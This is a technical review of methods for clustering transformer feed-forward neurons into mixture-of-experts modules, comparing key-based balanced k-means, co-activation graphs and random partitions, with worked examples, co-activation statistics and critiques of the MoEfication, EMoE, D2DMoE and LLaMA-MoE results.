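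Researchers who only want to find structure can use ordinary k-means, or a compromise between ordinary and balanced k-means. *Balanced k-means revisited* (De Maeyer, Sieranoja and Fränti, 2023) describes a version that at first minimises only the distances within clusters, then gives balance more weight in every round, and stops once the cluster sizes are equal enough for the user's purpose.

EMoE's appendix describes a different kind of constraint, in which the user sets conditions such as "must-link", which forces two points into the same cluster, and "cannot-link", which keeps them apart. But the algorithm it cites, by Malinen and Fränti, constrains only cluster size. Must-link and cannot-link conditions would also require knowing in advance which neurons belong together, which EMoE was designed to avoid. The main text says the splitting method comes from MoEfication, so the appendix is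 almost certainly wrong, and anyone repeating the work should use clusters of equal size.

### How many clusters

If all clusters are the same size, choosing the number of clusters also fixes how many neurons each one has. Zhang and colleagues chose 32 neurons per cluster after pilot experiments, which gives between 64 and 512 clusters depending on the T5 model. Smaller clusters mean the model has more of them to score for each token, while larger ones mean each selected cluster contains more neurons that are inactive on that token. Both considerations are about how much computation the model needs, so the choice of 32 is not evidence that modules have about 32 neurons.

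Qiu and colleagues mostly used 64 clusters, whatever the layer's width. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) used 96 clusters for an image model and 128 for Mistral 7B, whose 14,336 neurons do not divide evenly by 96. The clusters differ greatly in size.

| Source | Model | Neurons per layer | Clusters | Neurons per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | T5-Base | 3,072 | 96 | 32 |
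| Qiu and colleagues | BERT-Large | 4,096 | 64 | 64 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 11,008 | 64 | 172 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-30B | 17,920 | 256 | 70 |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | ViT-Base (images) | 3,072 | 96 | 32 |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 14,336 | 128 | 112 |
| Szatkowski and colleagues | BERT-Base | 3,072 | 512 | 6 |
| Szatkowski and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 |

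In the D2DMoE experiments, smaller clusters generally worked better, but with single-neuron clusters the router needed too much computation. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference from MoEfication to an extra round of training that made their models' activations sparser, so the models needed fewer neurons per token. Their result may not hold for a model without that training.

Minimizing the squared error is not enough to choose the number of clusters, because the error generally falls as the number rises and reaches zero when every neuron has its own cluster. When $n$ neurons are split at random into $m$ clusters, the squared error is on average $(n-m)/(n-1)$ of the total squared distance from the overall mean. In T5-Base, this baseline is 96.9% for 96 clusters and 83.4% for 512. Comparing the measured error with the baseline separates the effect of similar keys from the effect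 of having more clusters.

### Gated layers

In a gated layer, neuron $i$ contributes

$$\sigma(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

where $g_i$ is now its gate vector and $u_i$ its up vector. D2DMoE clusters the gate vectors and then divides the up and value vectors in the same way. Szatkowski and colleagues reason that the gate determines which neurons are silent. If $\sigma$ is ReLU and the gate's inner product is negative, the whole contribution is zero, whatever the up vector is. They replaced the activation function with ReLU in their main experiments, so the argument is exact there. With the smooth functions of most current models, a negative gate product only makes the contribution small.

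Clustering on gate vectors alone ignores the up vectors. A neuron with an open gate still contributes almost nothing if its up vector is nearly at right angles to the input. Two neurons with the same gate vector can therefore differ greatly in the strength of their response to a token, and also in its sign.

Joining the gate and up vectors into one long vector would restore this information, but it would also make the clustering depend on the sign of the up vector. That sign is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ does not change what the neuron computes. Two neurons with identical gate vectors and opposite up vectors respond equally strongly to every input, yet their joined vectors would be far apart in k-means. A method that uses up vectors should therefore treat $u$ and $-u$ as the same.

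Some papers don't specify which vectors were clustered. Pochinkov and colleagues mention only the input weights, but Mistral 7B has two sets of input weights. EMoE's equations describe a layer without gates, but Qiu and colleagues also applied the method to Llama models, which have gates. Anyone repeating either experiment has to check the code or try both options.

### Reordering the neurons

The clustering program returns a cluster number for every neuron. Sorting the neurons by this number puts each cluster in its own block. If each cluster has $s$ neurons, the $r$-th neuron of cluster $j$ moves to position $(j-1)s+r$. With 32 neurons per cluster, the second neuron of the third cluster moves to position 66.

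Let $K$ be the matrix with the keys as columns, $V$ the matrix with the value vectors as rows, and $P$ the permutation matrix that carries out the reordering. The reordered layer has keys $KP$, biases $bP$ and values $P^{\top}V$. Its output is

$$\sigma(xKP+bP)\,P^{\top}V+c=\sigma(xK+b)\,PP^{\top}V+c=\sigma(xK+b)\,V+c$$

The first equality holds because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, so shuffling before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. The output bias $c$ belongs to the layer as a whole, so it doesn't change. In a gated layer, the up vectors must be shuffled in the same way.

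Running the same text through both versions is a useful check. The two outputs can differ slightly because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, but a larger difference means that some bias, up vector or value vector did not move with its key.

Reordering the neurons by cluster matters mainly for speed, since a contiguous block is easier to skip. For analysis, a list of each neuron's cluster number is enough. The MoEfication code for testing accuracy leaves all weights in place and sets the activations of unselected clusters to zero.

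### Is the partition stable?

Balanced k-means returns clusters even if the keys contain no groups, and the result can depend on the starting centres. The MoEfication code fixes the random seed at 0, which makes the partition reproducible but doesn't show how much it would change with another seed.

Repeating the clustering with different seeds and keeping the best run often lowers the error considerably. Malinen and colleagues used fixed-size k-means to seat the 200 members of Finland's parliament at five tables according to their parties' political positions. The best of 100 runs had an error of 35.8, compared with an average of 77.5. Key vectors with hundreds of dimensions may behave differently, but running the algorithm only once is still risky.

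One can compare two runs by counting how many of the neuron pairs that share a cluster in the first run also share one in the second. With 96 clusters of 32 neurons, unrelated partitions would agree on about 1% of these pairs (31 out of 3,071). Rescaling this share so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives the adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of how similar two partitions are. Counting how often each pair shares a cluster over many runs shows which neurons almost always end up together and which change clusters from seed to seed. Since most keys in a layer probably have no close neighbours, it would not be surprising to find a stable core with many unstable neurons around it.

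A neuron can be in the wrong cluster even when every seed gives the same result. In the six-neuron example, all 15 possible pairs of starting neurons lead to {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, which puts neuron 4 in the wrong group every time. Two other checks reveal the problem. The first is to count the neurons that lie closer to another cluster's centre than to their own, since ordinary k-means would have moved them. The second is to change the number of clusters. With three clusters of two, the best partition is {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5, 6}, with an error of only 0.06, and neuron 4 is now grouped with neuron 2 instead of neurons 5 and 6.

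In a real layer, one can check in the same way whether neurons that share a cluster of 32 still share one when clusters have 64. The chance level is then about 2%, because larger clusters contain more pairs. The scaling, the treatment of biases and, in gated layers, the choice of input vectors are also worth varying. If the groups change substantially, any later finding about them depends on those choices.

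Pochinkov and colleagues also clustered randomly initialised versions of their two models, which shows how much apparent structure the algorithm finds in noise. If a trained layer's keys give neither a lower error relative to the total nor better agreement between seeds than random keys, the clustering has found little structure that came from training.

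## How to check the clusters against recorded activations

Key clustering uses no activation data, so its clusters are in effect a prediction about which neurons fire together. Testing the prediction means running the model on text, recording which neurons fire on each token, and checking whether neurons in the same cluster tend to fire together.

### The heat maps in EMoE

Qiu and colleagues made this comparison by eye. They plotted the activations of one layer's neurons, first in the model's original order and then sorted by cluster. The first plot looks random, but in the second the activity is concentrated in a few blocks and much of the layer is nearly inactive. They concluded that clustering the keys can identify modular parts of a standard model.

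The first plot is a useful control because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so cutting the layer into equal pieces gives a random partition. The contrast between the plots therefore suggests that the key clusters differ from chance groups, but they may differ only in how often their neurons fire. Suppose that all neurons fire independently of one another, half of them on 20% of tokens and half on 1%. Two frequent neurons will fire together on 4% of tokens and two rare ones on 0.01%, a 400-fold difference. Any method that puts the frequent neurons in the same clusters will therefore produce bright and dark bands.

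Key clustering could easily sort neurons by firing rate, because the average input shifts the thresholds of neurons with similar keys by similar amounts. A third plot, with the neurons sorted by firing rate alone, would show how much of the pattern comes from differences in firing rate.

Another heat map in the EMoE paper shows how often the model used each expert on eight language tasks. Expert 33 ran often on all eight. Expert 19 ran often on QQP, which is about whether two questions mean the same thing, and on MNLI, which is about whether one sentence follows from another. It hardly ran on MRPC, a paraphrase task like QQP, or on RTE, an entailment task like MNLI. Qiu and colleagues describe the choice of experts as dependent on the task, but the use of expert 19 does not seem to depend on the type of task. It may depend instead on the style or subject of the text, since QQP consists of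 questions from the website Quora and MRPC of sentences from the news.

Zhao and colleagues also rely on a heat map, for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with gated layers. They recorded activations on 48 tasks and compared the tasks pair by pair. Related tasks produced similar activity in the more specialised neurons, which appears as bright blocks along the map's diagonal. These blocks are groups of tasks, so they don't establish that the neurons form co-activation clusters, as Zhao and colleagues infer. Similar texts give a layer similar inputs, and it will respond to them similarly whether or not its neurons fall into groups.

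### Why frequent neurons mislead

A failed experiment in *LLM in a flash* (2023) shows that raw co-activation can be misleading. The researchers wanted to run language models on devices with too little memory to hold them, by loading neurons from storage only when needed. In OPT 6.7B, 3.3% of neurons were active on average. For each neuron, they found its "closest friend", the neuron in the same layer that fired with it most often. For nearly every neuron, this friend was active at least 95% of the times the neuron fired. They stored each neuron with its friend so the device could load both at once.

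The device kept loading the same few neurons because the most active neurons were the ones that fired most often with almost every other neuron. A neuron that fires on 95% of tokens will also fire on 95% of the tokens that activate any unrelated neuron.

*RIPPLE* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) likewise arranges neurons in a smartphone's storage by how often they fire together, without correcting for how often each fires overall. This suits its purpose because reading two neurons at once saves time whenever the model uses both, whatever the reason. The paper also presents heat maps of joint firing for several models and datasets as evidence that activations are strongly correlated, but two unrelated neurons that both fire often would also produce a bright cell.

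The co-activation graph in MoEfication has a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues weight the link between two neurons by multiplying their activations on every input where both are positive and adding up the products. A neuron that fires often or strongly therefore gets links with large weights to many others.

### Measuring co-activation

A simple correction is to divide by the rate expected from unrelated neurons. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which neuron $i$ fires, and $p_{ij}$ the share on which neurons $i$ and $j$ both fire. The lift of the pair is

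$$L_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

Lift is 1 for two neurons that fire independently. Two neurons that each fire on 2% of tokens, and together on 1%, have a lift of 25. A neuron that fires on 95% of tokens has a lift of 1 with any unrelated neuron, even though it is nearly always active when the other one is.

Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two neurons' firing rates, so two neurons that each fire on half of all tokens can't have a lift above 2, even if they always fire together. This makes lift hard to compare across layers with different sparsity. The correlation between the two neurons' on-off records is easier to compare, though its maximum falls below 1 when the firing rates differ.

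Second, lift is unreliable for rare neurons. Suppose two neurons each fire on 10 of 10,000 tokens. By chance they should fire together 0.01 times, so a single coincidence gives a lift of 100. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a joint count lies above its expected value. The paper applies it to the neurons that most influence the model's next token, rather than to all that fire, but rare neurons pose the same problem. It keeps a pair only if the z-score is at least 8 and the joint count is at least 5. The minimum count is necessary because, for counts this small, the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected value, here 0.1, so the single coincidence would have a z-score of 9.9 and pass the first condition.

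For a whole partition, it is safer to add up the rates before dividing. Summing over all pairs of neurons that share a cluster gives

$$W=\frac{\sum p_{ij}}{\sum p_i\,p_j}$$

and the same ratio over all pairs from different clusters gives $B$. If the clusters contain neurons that fire together, $W$ should be clearly larger than $B$. In T5-Base with 96 clusters of 32 neurons, about 48,000 of a layer's 4.7 million pairs share a cluster. Computing all the joint counts takes only one matrix multiplication. If $A$ is a table with a row for every token, a column for every neuron, and a 1 wherever a neuron fires, then $A^{\top}A$ contains the joint count of every pair.

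### Random partitions and held-out text

$W$ is best compared with its values for random partitions of the same sizes, scored on the same recording. Comparing it with 1 would be a mistake, because lift can exceed 1 even without any groups if some tokens activate more neurons than others. Suppose each neuron fires with a probability of 1% on half of all tokens and 5% on the other half, and that neurons otherwise fire independently. Each neuron then fires on 3% of tokens, but two neurons fire together on 0.13% instead of 0.09%, a lift of 1.4. The random partitions include this effect, and a few hundred of them are enough to estimate both the typical value of $W$ and how much it varies by chance.

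The 2023 paper on emergent modularity shows how far off a theoretical baseline can be. Zhang and colleagues tested whether clusters contained more neurons useful for distinguishing word senses than they would if the neurons for each pair of senses were scattered independently. At their significance level, about one random cluster in a thousand should pass. In a trained T5 model, 25% did, compared with 1.6% in an untrained one. The same neurons were often useful for many pairs of senses, so the assumption of independence was wrong. Zhang and colleagues could detect this because they had included random partitions.

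An ordinary random partition mixes neurons that fire often with neurons that fire rarely, which key clustering may not do. Lift corrects for each neuron's average firing rate, but not for everything that goes with that rate. For example, very active neurons may all respond to the same long texts. A stricter baseline sorts the neurons into bands with similar firing rates and shuffles the cluster labels only within each band, so that every shuffled cluster has nearly the same mix of firing rates as the original. If the key clusters still have a higher $W$, the reason must be something other than firing rates.

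Repeating the measurement without the most active neurons also helps. Shilov and colleagues label a neuron "always on" if it is among the most influential in its layer for more than 20% of prompts. They found only 17 such neurons in 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and removed them from their groups.

Key clustering uses no text, so the clusters can be tested on any text. But if researchers use a recording to choose the number of clusters or the threshold for firing, they should measure co-activation on other text. They should split the text by document, because neighbouring tokens often activate the same neurons. Shilov and colleagues formed their groups from ten million prompts and tested them on another ten million.

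Held-out text matters even more for groups built from activations. In the MoEfication paper, Zhang and colleagues report what share of the links in their co-activation graph ran between clusters. For T5-Large on SST-2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the share was below 0.1% in every decoder layer. However, they measured this on the same graph they had divided into clusters, using an algorithm designed to minimize such links. The decoder also has to produce only one word for this task, so it probably activates very few different sets of neurons. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the groups would do on other text, and it is no evidence about key clusters.

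### Comparing key clusters with activation clusters

Another test is to cluster the neurons again, using recorded activations instead of keys, and measure how well the two partitions agree. The second clustering can follow the procedure of Zhao and colleagues, who ran 210 text samples from 42 tasks through a model and averaged each neuron's gate activation over the tokens of each sample. This gave each neuron a profile of 210 numbers. They then set aside the neurons with the highest average activity and ran balanced k-means on the remaining profiles.

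K-means on raw profiles tends to group neurons by how active they are overall, which brings back the problem of frequent neurons. Yu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each neuron's averages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before looking for modules. Averaging over a sample also hides which tokens a neuron responded to. One neuron might fire only on names and another only on verbs, but if both are more active in news stories than in recipes, their profiles will look alike. Profiles that record each token separately are larger, but they match the definition of co-activation.

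The adjusted Rand index can then compare the key clusters with the activation clusters. A low value is hard to interpret on its own, because activation clusters also vary with the text and the starting centres. Comparing two activation partitions made from separate halves of the text gives an estimate of how much agreement is possible. A value of 0.3 for the key clusters would be impressive if those two partitions agree at 0.4, but would mean that the keys miss most of the structure if they agree at 0.9. Neither MoEfication nor EMoE reports such a comparison.

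### The average-key score

EMoE has to choose clusters for each token without first computing all the neurons. It does so with the average-key score, the inner product of the input with the mean of a cluster's keys. For a cluster $C_j$ of $s$ neurons, the score is

$$g_j(x)=x\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in C_j}k_i\Big)=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in C_j}x\cdot k_i$$

Apart from biases, an expert's score is the average pre-activation of the neurons in its cluster. When the EMoE heat map shows that a task used expert 33, that expert often had one of the highest scores.

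A larger score does not always mean more active neurons, although Qiu and colleagues state that it does. For example, if a cluster of four neurons has pre-activations of 5, −1, −1 and −1, the average is 0.5 and one neuron fires. If all four pre-activations are 0.4, the average is 0.4 and four neurons fire. The first cluster therefore gets a higher score even though fewer of its neurons are active.

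The score can also fail to pick the cluster with the higher total activation. The choice here could be defended on that criterion, since the first cluster's total is 5 and the second's is only 1.6. But if the first cluster's pre-activations were 5, −5, −1 and −1, its total would still be 5, while its score would fall to −0.5, below the second cluster's.

Such cases become less likely as the keys in a cluster become more similar, because the neurons' pre-activations then tend to lie closer to their average. The score therefore suits key clusters better than random ones. It also tends to vary more for tight clusters, because their average keys are longer. If 64 keys of length 1 are at right angles to each other, their average has a length of 0.125. If the average cosine between them is 0.1, the length is 0.34. The second cluster's scores will then vary almost three times as much if inputs point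 in all directions equally often, so it will appear more often at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. MoEfication removes this effect by using the cosine between the input and the average key.

When checking a partition, you can use the full recording to rank the clusters by how many of their neurons fired. If this ranking gives much better results than the average-key score, the problem is the score rather than the clusters.

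### How many active neurons the top clusters contain

In the EMoE paper, Qiu and colleagues tested how well the average-key score finds active neurons. They divided a layer into 64 clusters, ranked the clusters by score, and measured the share of all active neurons that the selected clusters contained. On SST-2, the top 8 clusters contained 26%, the top 16 contained 43%, and the top 32 contained 69%. The bottom 16 contained 12%. Results on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, were within about one percentage point of these. A router trained during fine-tuning did no better; its top 16 clusters contained 42% on SST-2.

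25% is too low a baseline for judging the 43%. Sixteen of 64 clusters contain a quarter of the neurons, so 25% is the right baseline only if the clusters are picked without looking at the input. The score favors clusters whose neurons have high pre-activations on the current token. Even in a random partition, some clusters will by chance contain more active neurons than others, and the score will tend to select them.

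To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that a token's pre-activations follow a normal distribution across the layer's neurons, and ignore biases. Qiu and colleagues used BERT-Large for this part of their analysis, so each cluster had 64 neurons. The average pre-activation of 64 randomly chosen neurons has a standard deviation one-eighth as large as that of a single neuron. The top quarter of clusters average 1.27 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, which raises the typical pre-activation of their neurons by 0.16 of a single neuron's standard deviation. This estimate holds even if some neurons are related, because random grouping scatters them across clusters. The table shows the resulting shares for three firing rates.

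| Clusters selected | Share of all neurons | Random partition, 50% of neurons active | Random partition, 10% active | Random partition, 2% active | Key clusters on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 12.5% | 15% | 17% | 20% | 26% |
| Top 16 | 25% | 28% | 32% | 35% | 43% |
| Top 32 | 50% | 54% | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| Bottom 16 | 25% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 12% |

The key clusters beat the estimate in every row, so they probably concentrate active neurons better than chance. But the advantage for the top 16 is between 8 and 15 percentage points instead of 18. The estimate assumes a normal distribution, and a real layer may have a few very large pre-activations that distort the ranking. Measuring the same shares for random partitions of the same layer would show whether the clusters beat chance, but the EMoE table doesn't include that measurement.

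The active neurons are also spread across far more clusters than necessary. If 10% of the 4,096 neurons were active, seven clusters could hold them all, yet the top 16 hold less than half of the active neurons.

Qiu and colleagues also weighted each active neuron by the strength of its activation. The top 16 clusters then held 50% of the total on SST-2 and 51% on CoLA. An increase is expected because a few strongly active neurons can raise a cluster's average. Some other entries in this table must be wrong. On CoLA, for instance, the table lists the bottom 8 clusters as holding 11% of the weighted activation and the bottom 16 as holding only 5%, although the 16 include the 8. The two numbers are probably swapped.

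### General and input-specific clusters

Clusters differ greatly in how often a model selects them. In the MoEfication paper, Zhang and colleagues ran T5-Small on SST-2 with 64 clusters in each encoder layer, and the model used 20% of them for each input. Some clusters ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%, whereas with even use each would have run on 20%.

Zhang and colleagues then sampled 10,000 inputs for each cluster in the last encoder layer and measured how similar the inputs were. Inputs for the most frequently selected clusters were about as similar to those of other clusters as to each other, while inputs for the least selected clusters were much more similar to each other. They therefore distinguish general clusters, which work on most inputs, from input-specific ones.

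The result for general clusters was almost guaranteed, because a cluster that runs on nearly every input must receive a nearly random sample of them. The result for rare clusters is more informative, because those clusters could have run on an unrelated mixture of tokens. The paper does not name the grouping method for this analysis, but its main T5 experiments used the co-activation graph with a trained router, so the clusters in it were probably not key clusters. For key clusters, the evidence is the contrast between experts 19 and 33 in the EMoE heat map.

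Single neurons show a similar division. Zhao and colleagues measured each neuron's average activation on each task, then divided the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. Neurons with a low value are universal, meaning they are about equally active on every task, and neurons with a high value are specialised. In Qwen2.5-7B, most neurons in the first and last layers were universal, while the middle layers had many specialised ones.

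A few general clusters can make a partition look better than it is. If they contain most of the neurons that fire on every token, selecting them each time will cover a large share of the activity whatever the input is. To detect this, one can take the 16 clusters with the most activity on other text and use them for every token. Only the coverage that token-by-token selection adds beyond this fixed set's coverage is evidence that different clusters respond to different inputs.

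### The six-neuron example with activations

In the six-neuron example, balanced k-means put neuron 4 with neurons 5 and 6 to keep the clusters equal in size. Recorded activations show the drawback of this grouping. The table gives the pre-activations when every neuron has a bias of −0.5 and the layer receives only two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Values for firing neurons are in bold.

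| Neuron | Key | Balanced cluster | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | A | **0.5** | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | A | **0.4** | −0.3 |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.2) | A | **0.4** | −0.7 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.4) | B | **0.3** | −0.1 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | B | −0.5 | **0.5** |
| 6 | (0.1, 0.9) | B | −0.4 | **0.4** |

Neuron 4 always fires with neurons 1, 2 and 3, and never with the other two neurons in its cluster. Every neuron fires on half of the inputs, so a pair that always fires together has a lift of 2 and a pair that never does has a lift of 0. For the balanced partition, $W$ is 1.33 and $B$ is 0.67. The clusters from ordinary k-means, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, have a $W$ of 2 and a $B$ of 0.

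If the model runs only the cluster with the higher average-key score, it runs A for the first input and B for the second, which covers five of the six activations, or 83%, and misses neuron 4. Random partitions into two clusters of three would cover 63% on average, even though each cluster has only half of the neurons. Four of the ten possible partitions, including the balanced one, tie on both coverage and $W$. These partitions keep neurons 5 and 6 together, and each puts a different one of the first four neurons with them. The recording shows that one of the first four neurons has to be in the wrong cluster, but these two inputs give no reason to choose neuron 4.

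## Running only some clusters: key clustering against random and activation-based groups

If the neurons in a cluster tend to fire together, a few clusters should be enough to reproduce a layer's output on any one token. Researchers test this by running only those clusters and measuring how much worse the model becomes. Strong activations count for more in this test than in a count of firing neurons, because leaving out a strong activation changes the output more than leaving out a weak one.

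### What the model loses by skipping clusters

The error in the layer's output is the sum of the skipped neurons' contributions. In the six-neuron example, running only cluster A on the input (1, 0) leaves out neuron 4, whose activation is 0.3, so the output is off by 0.3 times that neuron's value vector.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of clusters to run, scored every cluster for each token, and ran the highest-scoring ones. A good partition can still fail this test if the scores pick the wrong clusters, so the researchers combined three ways of grouping the neurons with four ways of scoring the groups. The three groupings were key clusters, groups based on recorded activations, and a random partition, which they made by cutting the model's original order of neurons into equal pieces.

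### The co-activation graph

The co-activation graph links neurons that fire together on recorded text. In symbols, the link between neurons $i$ and $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij}=\sum_x a_i(x)\,a_j(x)$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$. The inputs come from the training set of the task on which the model will later be tested.

A standard graph-partitioning algorithm then divides the neurons into groups of equal size, keeping the total weight of the links between groups low. It first shrinks the graph by merging strongly linked neurons into "super neurons". Next it splits the graph in two and swaps super neurons between the halves as long as this reduces the weight of the links between them. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of groups, so 128 groups take seven rounds. Finally, it restores the original neurons and continues swapping them one at a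 time.

In the six-neuron example, neurons 5 and 6 need a third member for their group. Separating neuron 1 from the other three cuts links with a total weight of 0.55, separating neuron 2 or 3 cuts 0.48, and separating neuron 4 cuts 0.39. The graph method therefore puts neuron 4 with neurons 5 and 6, which gives the same partition as balanced k-means on the keys, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Counts of joint firing left the four neurons tied, but the graph also takes firing strength into account, and neuron 4 fires most weakly.

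### Four ways to choose clusters

The first scoring method computes the whole layer and adds up the activations in each cluster. This saves no computation, but it shows how well a partition could do with a nearly perfect router. The router is not quite perfect because the sum of activations only approximates how much a cluster matters. For example, if one cluster has activations of 3 and 0 and another has 2 and 2, the second has the larger sum, but skipping the first would cause the larger squared error in the activations (9 against 8). The sum also ignores the value vectors, whose contributions can differ in length or cancel out. Zhang and colleagues used this approximation because there are too many combinations of clusters to search for the best one directly.

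A practical router has to choose clusters before their neurons run. It can use the average-key score, which MoEfication computes as a cosine, or a small network trained to predict each cluster's total activation from the layer's input. Zhang and colleagues trained one predictor per layer on nearly 500,000 recorded inputs, and each predictor took a few minutes to train. For T5-Large on SST-2, the predictors were about 80% accurate in the encoder and 70% accurate in the decoder.

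The last method scores each cluster with the key of one randomly chosen neuron in it. It is meant as a weak baseline, but it also shows how well one neuron represents the rest of its cluster.

### The results for T5-Large

Zhang and colleagues tried all twelve combinations on T5-Large, splitting the 4,096 neurons in each layer into 128 groups of 32. The model ran about 26 groups, or 20% of the neurons, on each token. They tested it on SST-2 (film reviews), MNLI (sentence pairs), and RACE (multiple-choice questions from reading exams). The table gives the accuracy in percent.

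| How the groups are chosen | Grouping | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups run | none | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| True activations | Random | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| True activations | Key clusters | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| True activations | Co-activation graph | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Trained predictor | Random | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Trained predictor | Key clusters | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
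| Trained predictor | Co-activation graph | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Average key | Random | 90.3 | 75.9 | 56.7 |
| Average key | Key clusters | 86.7 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| Average key | Co-activation graph | 92.2 | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| One neuron's key | Random | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| One neuron's key | Key clusters | 70.6 | 36.4 | 41.8 |
| One neuron's key | Co-activation graph | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

When groups are chosen by their true activations, even random groups preserve between 97.5% and 99.7% of the original accuracy. So a model's good performance on 20% of its neurons is hardly evidence of modules. It results mostly from sparse firing. On MNLI, an average input activates 2.44% of T5-Large's neurons, or about 100 per layer. If these were scattered at random over 128 groups, the best 26 groups would contain about 56 of them, and choosing groups by total activation would favour the strongest.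 Losing the others evidently does little harm to accuracy.

This leaves little room for a better grouping to score higher. Key clusters beat random groups by 1.5 points on MNLI and 0.9 on RACE, and lose by 0.4 on SST-2, a difference of three or four of the 872 sentences in its development set. Running 5% of the neurons instead of 20% would be a harder test and would separate good partitions from bad ones much more clearly, because a perfect partition could fit all 100 active neurons into four groups of 32.

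With the trained predictor, key clusters beat random groups by 1.8, 3.4 and 3.7 points, probably because their total activation is easier to predict. Neurons with a common trigger activate together, whereas the total for a random group depends on 32 unrelated triggers. On RACE, random groups lose 5.0 points when the predictor replaces the true activations, while key clusters lose only 2.2. This is the paper's best evidence that key clusters reflect when neurons fire.

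With the predictor, key clusters and co-activation groups perform almost equally well. Zhang and colleagues call the co-activation graph the best method overall, but it beats key clusters by 0.3 points on RACE, ties them on MNLI, and trails them by 0.5 points on SST-2. This is a respectable result for the keys, because the graph used activations from the same task on which the model was tested.

With the average-key score, however, key clusters do worse than random groups on SST-2 and MNLI, by 3.6 and 9.6 points, although the score should suit clusters of similar keys best. The paper does not explain why. The cosine may be part of the reason, because it divides each cluster's score by the length of its average key. That length is almost the same for all random groups, so the division hardly affects their ranking. But it differs between tight and loose key clusters, so dividing by it can rank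 a cluster with little activation above one with a lot.

When groups are selected using a single neuron's key, the model scores 36.4% on MNLI with key clusters and does equally badly with random groups. Guessing among the three answers gives about 33%. One key in a cluster is therefore a poor guide to the other 31, as expected if most keys have no close neighbours. With co-activation groups, the model reaches 68.5%. Neurons in these groups may share triggers, but the graph's bias towards frequent neurons could also explain the result. The paper has no comparison with a fixed set of groups, which would settle this.

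The rest of the MoEfication results use the co-activation graph with the trained predictor. T5-XLarge kept nearly 98% of its accuracy on SST-2 and MNLI with 10% of its neurons, whereas T5-Small needed 30% to 40%. This is consistent with the larger model's sparser firing, and again could happen even if the neurons did not form modules. Permanently removing small weights did much more damage for a similar reduction in computation, so choosing neurons based on the input does matter.

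### A better router for the same clusters

D2DMoE kept key clustering and changed almost everything else. The extra training that Szatkowski and colleagues used to make activations sparser adds a penalty, which for a layer with activations $a_i$ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

If $m$ neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, this equals $m$. After splitting the layers, they trained a router to predict the length of each expert's output vector, which takes the value vectors into account. The model then runs every expert whose predicted length is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the largest. With $\tau=0.1$ and predicted lengths of 5, 2, 0.4 and 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5, so the model runs two experts. On another token it may run ten. MoEfication always runs the same number of experts, even though some tokens activate many more neurons than others.

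A poor router can make a partition look much worse than it is, as happened when MoEfication failed on Gemma-2B, a Google language model with gated layers. Szatkowski and colleagues traced the failure to MoEfication's released code, which sets the router's training targets by dividing each expert's total activation by the largest total in the batch. Large language models produce a few activations thousands of times bigger than the rest, so nearly every target ends up close to zero and the router learns to predict zero for most experts. Replacing only the router improved the results considerably, even without the sparsity penalty or the variable number of experts.

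On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the full D2DMoE method kept 94.3% of Gemma-2B's original accuracy at half the computation, against 75.4% for MoEfication. The original accuracy was only 68.4%, so these figures correspond to accuracies of about 64.5% and 51.6%. Answering "yes" every time would score about 62%, and D2DMoE does no better than that at a tenth of the computation. Its language-modelling results are stronger, with a lower loss than MoEfication at every budget. These results show that key clusters are usable in gated models, but Szatkowski and colleagues did not run their router on random groups, so they did not test whether key clusters work better than random ones.

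### LLaMA-MoE and the case for random groups

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-MoE*, compared four ways of splitting neurons into experts, and the random split had the best average score on the two benchmarks they tracked. They converted LLaMA-2 7B into a mixture of experts, added an untrained router, and trained the whole model further on ordinary text. The key-based split, which used balanced k-means, did much worse than the random one, though they trained it on only 15 billion tokens, compared with 200 billion for their final models. The other two methods estimated how much the model's loss would change without each neuron and allowed experts to share important neurons.

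Their explanation is that the router and the experts learn at the same time, so any other split may introduce a bias that makes recovery harder. Training also pushed the router to use all experts about equally often, which suits random groups because they all have a similar mix of neurons. Equal use conflicts with key clusters if some are useful on nearly every token and others only rarely.

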